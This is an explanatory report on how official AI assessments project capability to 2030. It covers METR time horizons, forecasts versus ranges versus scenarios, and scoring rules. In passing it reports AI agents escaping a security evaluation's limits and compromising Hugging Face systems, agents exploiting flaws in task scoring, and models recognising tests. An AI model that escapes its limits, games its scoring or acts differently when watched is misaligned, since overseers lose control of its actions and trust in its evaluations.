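# Scenario ranges and point forecasts of AI capability in official assessments

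## Who assesses future AI capability, and what they measure

An official assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a report that a government or intergovernmental body writes or commissions to inform policy. Such reports cover what AI systems can do, what benefits and harms follow, and how certain these findings are. Most now also project what AI will be able to do by about 2030. A few describe a single expected path, but more set out several without predicting which will happen. Ministries rely on these projections when deciding on power supply or cyber defence, because their decisions will take effect when AI systems that nobody can test yet are in use.

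### The assessing bodies

The best-known assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments mandated it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the writing team has full discretion over the text. An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives only technical feedback on drafts. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the 2026 edition narrows the focus to risks that arise among the most capable of them.

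The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* in February 2026. The UK Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice and long-range analysis, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contributes mostly to measurement. It developed Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations. METR, a research organisation that tests how capable AI systems are, moved its own testing to Inspect (METR, 2026).

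The newest body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and must issue a report each year, according to the United Nations Information Center in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity, and their mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

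These bodies share people and research. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 report. The OECD has a representative on the advisory panel of that report, whose scenarios draw on OECD research. Agreement between two of these documents about the future is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgements.

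### What the UN panel has published about future capability

By December 2026 the UN panel had published a preliminary report and two shorter thematic briefs. The preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), released in July, describes future capability, though loosely. Its executive summary cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The panel adds that if that rate continues, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

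A later passage lists possible trajectories. In the short term, the panel foresees larger models and early agents that handle real-world tasks. In the medium term, it foresees "world models", which simulate how an environment will respond to an action, along with networks of cooperating agents and AI joined to robotics. Its long-term list includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel also mentions a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data that hampers steady progress, but it does not develop a scenario in which the shortage prevents these advances. It puts the developments in order but gives no dates or probabilities, so a planner cannot tell whether the medium term means 2028 or 2040, and no later observer could show that the panel had the timing wrong.

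The same report gives numerical estimates of AI's effect on the economy, but no numbers for AI progress itself beyond the measured trend. The economic estimates differ widely, from a gain of under 1% in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold. The report also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, whose median forecast was that AI would contribute about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

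The briefs do not fill the gap. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from September 2026, examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a security evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel gives no probability or timing for a severe loss of control. The November 2026 brief covers how countries can build AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. The panel's next opportunity to be more definite is the annual report it is preparing for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

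### Why a report on risk needs a view of the future

Bengio and colleagues look beyond harms that have already happened because of what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel describes the same problem but emphasizes the risk of waiting, since it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists.

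A calculation using the panel's figures shows how large the problem is. Suppose a regulation takes two years to go from first draft to legal force, and agents can handle two-hour software tasks when drafting begins. If the length doubles every seven months, agents will handle tasks of about 22 hours when the regulation takes effect. If it doubles every four months, they will handle tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. In either case, a regulation written for the systems available at drafting would not fit those in use when it took effect. The two projected task lengths also differ by a factor of almost six, even though both doubling rates lie within the spread that the panel reports.

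A government can use a projection of AI capability to compare the harm a premature rule would do if progress is slow with the harm a late rule would do if progress is fast. Governments still risk acting too early or too late, because a projection of capability is not evidence that a particular harm will occur, and a government that acts on a bad projection makes the mistake of acting too early with more confidence.

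### Compute, algorithms and benchmarks

Assessors build their view of the future partly from what goes into AI systems and partly from how the systems perform on tests.

Forecasters most closely follow training compute, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. It is useful to them because data centres take years to plan and build, so current spending gives some indication of how much compute will be available later. The UN panel puts the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies at roughly $150 billion in 2023 and a projected $770 billion in 2026. The other main input is algorithmic efficiency, which improves when researchers find training methods that need less compute to reach the same performance. The effects of the two inputs multiply. In a hypothetical case where a developer used four times as much compute as the year before, and better methods needed only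 a third as much compute for the same performance, the effect would equal a twelvefold increase in compute with the old methods. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to project because it depends on discoveries, which companies have reasons to keep secret.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ considerably in capability.

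Researchers usually measure performance by giving successive models a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores have risen fast. The UN panel reports that the best result on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

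Those numbers also show why benchmarks are a poor basis for forecasts. Once a model scores 95%, the next one may be much better and barely raise the score. The panel adds that models may have memorised the answers from their training data, and that some can recognise when they are being tested. The research group Epoch AI combines roughly 40 benchmarks into a single index, which avoids the ceiling of any one test, but a minister would struggle to tell whether a gain of 15 points a year on that index is large.

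### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is meant to measure AI capability on a scale with no built-in ceiling, in a unit that people understand. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success. They found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

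METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. The researchers assemble more than a hundred tasks, chiefly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can check. For most tasks, they pay skilled professionals to do the work and take the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the task's length. They run the AI agent six times on every task and look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, they fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

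Take GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long. Nothing went wrong in the measurement. The gap reflects how gently the curve slopes. METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of task length, and two points are enough to recover it:

odds of success = (137 / *t*)^0.81

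where *t* is the task length in minutes and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 137 minutes the odds are 1 to 1. At 25 minutes they are 4 to 1, which is 80%. A one-hour task comes out at about 66%, and an eight-hour task at about 26%, so the model still finishes some work far beyond its "horizon". Carried to 99%, the same curve gives a length of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

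*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the idea that an agent has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of work, so that its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. The slope METR found is gentler than that. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a strict half-life would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, but METR found 25. The difference probably comes from the tasks, because length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success rate reaches 80% only on tasks so short that few of them are ones the model always fails.

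The choice of threshold therefore changes how advanced AI sounds. GPT-5 can do half-hour jobs at the 80% threshold and jobs of more than two hours at the 50% threshold. A department that wants to hand over routine work needs to know what a system does reliably. One worried about attackers has more reason to look at the 50% figure or even lower, because attackers can try again after a failure.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended. METR's human testers started each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so a two-hour horizon represents less work than an experienced colleague could do in two hours. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Estimates also change with the set of tasks used. METR re-estimated 14 models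 on a larger set in January 2026, so two documents may quote different figures for the same model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A constant doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean constant progress in whatever makes tasks hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

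### One prediction, a range or several scenarios

Even measurements of existing models have wide margins of error. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range spans more than two doublings, or over a year of progress at the seven-month rate. Assessors forecasting to 2030 must also account for uncertainty about the rate of growth and about whether growth will stay exponential. Past data cannot settle the second question. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 better than a straight line did, but a curve that later flattens also looks exponential early on, and tiny differences in the early data imply very different ceilings.

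A body that assesses future AI capability can publish a single predicted value for 2030, which is easy to use but very likely wrong. It can instead publish a lower and an upper value, or describe several distinct futures and the path to each. If it gives a range or several futures, it must also decide whether to attach probabilities or leave readers to supply their own.

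## Forecasts, projections, ranges and scenarios are different claims

The same number can appear in an official assessment as a prediction, as one end of a range, as the result of a calculation based on an assumption, or as a detail in a scenario. Different events would prove each of these claims wrong, and some are almost impossible to disprove.

### Point forecasts

A point forecast is a single predicted value or date for a future quantity. It summarizes a probability distribution, in which some values seem likelier than others, even if the forecaster never writes that distribution down. The forecast could be the mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It could also be the median, which is the middle value, with no more than half of the probability on either side, or the mode, which is the most likely value.

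These can differ widely for AI task lengths. Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 10 hours today, and a forecaster wants to estimate the horizon two years from now but is unsure how fast it will double.

| Doubling time | Her probability | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 35% | 40 hours |
| 8 months | 25% | 80 hours |
| 6 months | 25% | 160 hours |
| 4 months | 15% | 640 hours |

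Her mode is 40 hours, her median is 80 and her mean is 170. The mean is highest because the unlikely 640-hour case alone adds 96 hours to it. She could honestly publish any of the three. The gap between them is typical of exponential growth, which gives the possible results a long tail on the high side.

Whether a point forecast is good depends on how the error is measured. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a forecaster can expect the lowest squared error by giving the mean and the lowest absolute error by giving the median. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" knows the process and forecasts its true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error. But the pessimist narrowly has the lowest absolute error, because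 the median is less than half the mean, and the optimist has the lowest error relative to the forecast. Gneiting concludes that a forecaster must either know the error measure in advance or state which summary, such as the mean or median, the number represents.

The mode, or most likely value, is harder to check than the mean or median. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) cites proofs that, even for distributions with a single peak, no error measure reliably rewards forecasters for giving the mode of a continuous quantity. When an assessment gives the "most likely" date for a capability, that forecast is therefore hard to evaluate.

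### Ranges

A range is hard to interpret without its coverage, the probability that the true value lies within it. The forecaster above could publish a range of 80 to 160 hours with 50% coverage, or 40 to 160 hours with 85%. If the horizon then reached 640 hours, a reader who had seen only the end points could not tell whether the forecaster had been unlucky or badly overconfident.

A single miss does not refute a range with 80% coverage, because the forecaster expects one miss in five, but a long record can. About sixteen of twenty such ranges should contain the truth, and if only eight do, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) gives the usual standard, which is that ranges should be as narrow as possible while containing the truth about as often as their stated coverage implies.

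Bengio and colleagues project that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year, but they don't say how likely the actual gain is to fall within that range. Over four years, a twofold annual gain compounds to 16-fold and a sixfold annual gain to about 1,300-fold. A planner cannot tell from the range whether to treat a 1,300-fold gain as a serious possibility or an extreme one.

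### Projections

A projection is a conditional claim that B will follow if A holds. It is refuted only if A holds and B does not occur. If A turns out to be false, the projection is not refuted, however far events end up from B.

Bengio and colleagues write that "if capabilities continue to improve at their current rate", AI systems will by 2030 complete well-scoped software tasks that take engineers multiple days. The current rate is a doubling every seven months of the 80% time horizon, which they put at about 30 minutes. Five years of such doubling gives about 190 hours, so "multiple days" follows by arithmetic, with a wide margin. If the doubling time stretched to two years, systems would reach only about three hours, but the claim would still not be false, because it applies only if the current rate continues.

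A reader who wants a forecast from this projection needs two more numbers:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

Suppose a ministry thinks the trend has a 50% chance of holding. It thinks AI is 95% likely to be able to do multi-day tasks if the trend holds and 40% likely if it doesn't, since a trend can also break by speeding up. The projection helps only with the 95% estimate, but the overall probability depends on all three numbers. It is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 67.5%.

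Forecasters can attach a probability to a conditional claim too. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, skilled generalist forecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. If that condition is never met, nobody can score the 18% forecast.

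### Scenarios

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future and the path to it, offered as one of a set. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reached much the same definition in *Defining scenario*. They collected more than 400 statements of what scenarios are, kept 77 and grouped their most frequent words. They found that scenarios are plausible stories about the future, shaped by forces largely outside the user's control, and that they come in sets whose members differ in important ways. They also quote the view that scenarios come from "causal rather than probabilistic thinking".

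"The time horizon will be 40 hours in 2030" is therefore not a scenario. It could become part of one if the writer explained what led to that outcome, such as a fall in investment that left developers unable to pay for larger training runs, and presented it alongside other futures in which investment continued.

A critic can fault a scenario before any of its dates arrive by showing that its steps contradict each other or that one of them is impossible. A scenario does not claim that the future it describes will happen, so it is not wrong merely because events turn out differently. The UN climate panel's 2014 glossary, reproduced on the energy-modelling wiki openmod, states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts", though climate researchers have argued over whether to give them probabilities. A set of scenarios also fails if what happens resembles none of them.

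Including a future in the set also does not show that the writers think it likely. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) cause no large-scale misuse because it thought the misuse cases mattered more for policy, though it did not consider the omitted futures unlikely.

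### From war games to oil companies

The scenario method comes from military planning. In *Political-Military Scenarios*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, DeWeerd (1967) recalls hearing a general ask in 1944 for the "scenario" of a recent military event. DeWeerd thought the general was joking, because the word then belonged to film and radio. Scenarios gave war games a context. In one game without that context, the player for Britain responded to a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado.

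DeWeerd insisted that writing a scenario and predicting single events "are two different things". In DeWeerd's view, one mistake ruins a prediction, but the credible parts of a good scenario make up for a weak one. As a claim about probability this is backwards, because a story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of coming true. DeWeerd's rule makes sense only for readers who use the scenario to think through a problem. DeWeerd also warned against scenarios written to make a particular weapons system look good.

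Herman Kahn, who began his career at RAND in the late 1940s (Hudson Institute, *Herman Kahn*), did the most to spread the scenario method. Spaniol and Rowland relate one account in which Kahn took the word from the humorist Leo Rosten and liked it because it suggested making up a story more than forecasting. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events".

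The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell ran its first scenario exercise in the same year. Its planner Pierre Wack knew Kahn's approach and tried it at Shell's French company. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how the French team combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of France's oil market, to get four scenarios. These were little help to decision makers. Wack came to think that putting numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as an oil price of $20 or $40, was only a first step, and that planners also had to work out which future events were already settled. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, something extraordinary is certain to happen downstream within days.

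Wack objected that forecasts are often right, so companies come to trust them, and then the forecasts fail during major shifts, when they matter most. He reproduces a range for world oil demand that a well-respected oil company published in 1978. By 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

Shell's scenarios became famous because they seemed to have anticipated the 1973 oil crisis. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, is sceptical of that claim. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence people, for instance by circulating its first set to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from the oil-exporting countries. That is close to the abuse DeWeerd had warned of, and it gives readers of any official scenarios a reason to ask who chose them.

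Shell's practice was also only one of several. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the techniques into three main schools. Spaniol and Rowland contrast the Shell tradition, which values plausibility, with one school concerned with preferred futures and another with probable ones. Leaving out probabilities is therefore one school's custom and not part of the definition of a scenario.

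### Which claims can be scored

For a yes-or-no event, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score "proper" if, like this one, it gives forecasters no reason to report anything but their true belief.

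For ranges, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the interval score, which is also proper:

interval score = width of the range + (2/*α*) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

where *α* is 1 minus the coverage, with the probability of a miss split equally between the two sides. At 80% coverage *α* is 0.2, so each hour outside the range costs ten points. Say one forecaster gives 40 to 160 hours at that coverage and another gives 20 to 640. If the horizon turns out to be 100 hours, they score 120 and 620, and the narrow range wins. If it turns out to be 300, the first forecaster scores 120 + 10 × 140 = 1,520 and the second still scores 620. Had the first forecaster claimed only 50% coverage, the same miss would have cost 4 points an hour, for a total of 680. Without a stated coverage, nobody can calculate the score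 at all.

The penalty for wide ranges is essential because, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes, a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. The benchmark, which tests language models as forecasters, also scores the logarithms of values so that questions with large numbers don't dominate the average. Logarithms would suit time horizons too.

An assessor can score weighted scenarios by adding up one Brier term for each scenario, provided the writers have said how to tell which one happened. Suppose a body gives 10% to stalled progress, 25% to slow progress, 40% to continued progress and 25% to acceleration. If the continued-progress scenario happens, the total is 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.36 + 0.0625 = 0.495. An unweighted set has no probabilities to score. An assessor who assigned 25% to each of four scenarios would get 0.75 whatever happened, and would be attributing to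 the writers a belief they never expressed.

The only remaining test of a set of scenarios is whether events fell somewhere within it, and this test favors wide ranges because it doesn't penalize width. The four OECD scenarios that Bengio and colleagues reproduce run from stagnation to systems that match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks by 2030. Almost any outcome would fall within that range, so a hit would be very weak evidence of forecasting skill.

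### How one claim turns into another

Bengio and colleagues also report that experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so it is more useful to read 55% as the experts' median forecast of the best result by 2027. A best result of 90% would then be an error of 35 percentage points.

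Their executive summary is harder to test. They write that between now and 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover almost every outcome, and the sentence asserts that none of them can be dismissed. Even rapid acceleration up to 2030 would not show that a slowdown had been implausible in February 2026. To refute the claim, a critic would need to show that shortages of data or energy, for example, could not have slowed progress. The sentence also doesn't specify how unlikely a future can be and still count as plausible.

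A small edit can change what kind of claim a sentence makes. An official who shortens the projection about current rates to "AI will do multi-day tasks by 2030" has turned it into a forecast. Someone who treats a plausible plateau as a reason to wait has implicitly given it a high probability. Others mistake the middle of a range for the best estimate. In the doubling-time example, the full range runs from 40 to 640 hours, and the forecaster sees only a 15% chance of reaching the midpoint of 340 hours.

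A single chapter can use the same range both as an estimate of past progress and as a projection. Bengio and colleagues report that past data suggest training efficiency improved about threefold a year, and that studies cannot rule out rates from twofold to sixfold. That range reflects uncertainty about the past, but the summary at the start of the chapter uses it as a projection for the years to 2030.

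## How the International AI Safety Report has described the path to 2030

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* series published an interim report, two full editions and two shorter updates. It first described the possible paths of AI progress with three undefined adverbs, and later with four descriptions of AI in 2030. It never gave any path a probability, though several passages suggest that some are more likely than others.

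### May 2024: experts disagree

In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that experts "variously support the possibility" of capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The UK government, which commissioned the report, listed the three speeds among its key takeaways. The report does not define these speeds or give an end date, so later events could not show whether progress had been rapid or extremely rapid.

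The International AI Safety Report's only dated figures for future growth are for inputs to AI systems, and they stop at the end of 2026. If trends continued, some models would by then use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models of 2023, with methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Together, these would give a gain of 120 to 2,000 times. The report offers no way to convert these figures into a level of ability, and states that there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

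Researchers disagreed mainly about what larger training runs can achieve. Some pointed to steady gains on benchmarks as developers added compute and data, and thought further scaling could lead to roughly human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. Others argued that deep learning, the technique behind current systems, lacks causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to generalise from little data. They thought progress needed conceptual breakthroughs, which might take many years.

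The highlights of the interim report also record that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". The second description is less precise, because it fits both someone who gives extremely rapid progress a 5% chance and someone who gives it 70%. Readers also cannot tell how many experts held each view. The summaries of the later editions contain no such comparison of expert views.

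### January 2025: evidence for every speed

In the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) kept the same three speeds but made a stronger claim about them. Capabilities could advance at any of the three, and "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". Taken literally, this is impossible because the three speeds exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, and the same body of evidence cannot make all three more likely. Bengio presumably meant that each speed is supported by some of the evidence.

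The International AI Safety Report cited some evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress in AI. In favour of slow progress, adding irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems cut the accuracy of an early version of OpenAI's o1 model by 17.5%. In favour of rapid progress, the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 94.8% in three years. In favour of extremely rapid progress, AI systems were starting to help develop AI. In one set of experiments, AI agents did better than human experts at research engineering when both had two hours or less, though the experts did better when they had eight hours or more. According to the report, few researchers had studied how such help would affect the pace of progress.

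This edition also estimated that, if recent trends continued, developers would by 2030 use about 10,000 times as much training compute as they had used for the largest models of 2023. Bengio judged such growth likely to be feasible, and thought it more likely than not that the pace would become unsustainable after the 2020s. The series thus first used 2030 as the date until which training runs could keep growing. The judgements of likelihood concerned compute, and no passage described what AI would be able to do by then.

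The report was completed on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a signed note about them. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that the pace of AI progress "may remain high or even accelerate". Footnotes in the summary and in the section on future capability refer to this note. The main text therefore presents three speeds of progress as equally supported, while the note in the opening pages gives a reason to favour the faster two.

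### October and November 2025: two updates

Bengio's team started publishing Key Updates because a yearly report could not keep pace with the field. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) covered changes in capability since January. None of its highlights concerns 2030. Its most useful figure for forecasting is the 50% time horizon of the leading systems, which had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That implies a doubling time of at most 4.4 months, well below the seven-month average since 2019. Two record-setting models are weak evidence of a faster trend, but the figure fits capabilities advancing "extremely rapidly" at least as well as "rapidly".

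The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which focused on safeguards, reported that models anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. If that gap persists, downloadable models, which no developer can withdraw, will reach each new level of capability within a year of the best systems.

### February 2026: four descriptions of 2030

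The 2026 edition renamed the section on future capability from "Capabilities in coming years" to "Capabilities by 2030". Bengio writes in the foreword that the writers drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, to give policymakers something more specific. The institute's forecasts are of single quantities, such as benchmark scores and electricity use. The OECD supplied four scenarios, each with a description of AI in 2030, a path to it and a historical analogue.

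| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and levelled off at 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed |
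| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though mostly not at physical ones | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios in the 2026 edition are much more useful to policymakers than the three adverbs in earlier editions. "Extremely rapidly" describes a rate, so the result depends on the starting point and on how long the rate lasts. The fastest scenario describes a result that an observer in 2030 could look for. The pathways also let an official who doubts a scenario say which step seems wrong. The range now includes the possibility that AI stops advancing, whereas in earlier editions it still advanced under the slowest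 option.

The added detail also revealed differences within the text. Bengio and colleagues project that AI will complete software tasks of "multiple days" by 2030, but in their scenario for continued progress, AI does professional tasks that take a month. The two lengths are similar, because the 190 hours behind the projection are a little over a working month. However, the projection covers only well-specified software tasks, while the scenario includes many other kinds of professional work.

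The report's figures for training compute are harder to reconcile. In the section summary, training compute grows 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. On the next page, the current trend implies growth of about 3,000-fold. Both figures are consistent with fivefold annual growth, over three years for the smaller and five years for the larger.

### What the four analogues show

The aircraft example shows that a long period of progress can end and not resume, but it can't be used to predict when. A forecaster in 1945 who expected faster airliners within five years would have been right, and we can't tell from the history of aviation whether AI in 2026 is at a stage like aviation's in 1945 or in 1960. The pathway for stalled progress also starts with AI methods reaching "fundamental limits", whereas the limits on airliners were largely economic. Concorde carried passengers at about twice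 the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines ever bought it. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for a stall in which investors stop funding the work, which the pathway also mentions. Even a lasting stall would not justify complacency, since air travel kept growing for decades after planes stopped getting faster, and AI could likewise go on changing work and security long after its capabilities level off.

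Antibiotic research has run short of easy discoveries. The same could happen to AI if the easiest improvements in training have already been made. But a new antibiotic does little to help chemists find the next one, whereas AI developers use existing models to write code and generate training data for their successors. The incentives also differ, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to prevent resistance, which keeps sales low, while AI companies try to sell each new model as widely as they can.

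Moore's law shows that exponential growth can survive for decades, through many changes of technique. Its weakness as an analogue for AI training is that it made computing cheaper, while training compute has grown mostly through higher spending. Bengio showed in the January 2025 edition that the computing power a dollar buys was rising 1.35-fold a year, and the compute used to train notable models fourfold. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that spending on a leading training run roughly triples each year. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of such a run at about $500 million in the 2026 edition. Five more years at that rate would take it above $100 billion, so this trend could break for lack of money, which did not happen to Moore's law for a long time.

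DNA sequencing is a precedent for new methods accelerating progress, which is part of the pathway for the fastest scenario. That scenario also involves AI contributing more and more to its own development, which has no parallel in DNA sequencing because sequencing machines did not design better sequencing machines. Sequencing is also one well-defined job, and doing it faster and more cheaply is a much narrower achievement than matching people across cognitive work.

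All four examples were chosen in hindsight, one for each shape of curve. They show that every shape has occurred but not how often, and a reader who sees one example per scenario may conclude that the four are about equally common. Estimating how common each one is would require taking a large sample of technologies that were improving exponentially, chosen without regard to what happened next, and counting how many stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated within five years.

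### Hints about which path is likelier

According to Bengio and colleagues, there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". This could mean that experts hold firm but opposing views, as some did in the interim report, or that most are unsure. If experts are confident but divided, a ministry can look at which side has forecast better so far, but if most are unsure, it can only wait for evidence and prepare for several outcomes.

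Other passages are less neutral. The 2026 edition states in its introduction that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", and its executive summary describes current trends as "consistent with continued improvement". Neither statement contradicts the lack of consensus, because experts can agree on the direction of progress and still disagree about its speed. The first counts against the scenario in which progress stalls. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a trend can be consistent with continued improvement until shortly before it ends, as the trend in aircraft speeds was in the 1950s.

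In the technical supplement to the same section, Bengio and colleagues judge that energy will "likely not" prevent compute from growing this decade and that chip production is unlikely to. Shortages of hardware and energy, which appear in the OECD's pathway for slower progress, are therefore less likely to cause a slowdown. It would have to come mainly from the limits of current methods, a shortage of good data or a loss of investment. Bengio and colleagues name doubt about future investment as a major reason why capabilities are uncertain.

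The International AI Safety Report comes closest to judging the pace of progress in a short passage headed "Updates". It says that events since January 2025 have "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the previous edition. That edition described rapid progress only with an adverb, so almost any year of clear improvement would have matched it. Some of the evidence cited concerns spending plans, such as data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which show what companies expect AI to do rather than what it can do. The passage still amounts to a judgement that progress in 2025 was not slow, but it does not help a reader choose between rapid and extremely rapid progress, even though the October update had reported a year of growth well above the average rate.

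Together, these passages justify giving stalled progress a fairly low weight, but they do not rank the other three scenarios. The closest figure to a probability of acceleration comes from the pilot study, in which skilled forecasters saw an 8% chance of six years' progress in two. The OECD's fastest scenario does not require a speed-up that large.

### How the drafting process shapes the text

The rules for the first report, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), required the writers to state clearly where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy. The Expert Advisory Panel would see a near-final draft, and the chair would try to bring its members to a consensus. If that failed, the chair would decide, and members who still disagreed could have their views printed in a footnote or appendix.

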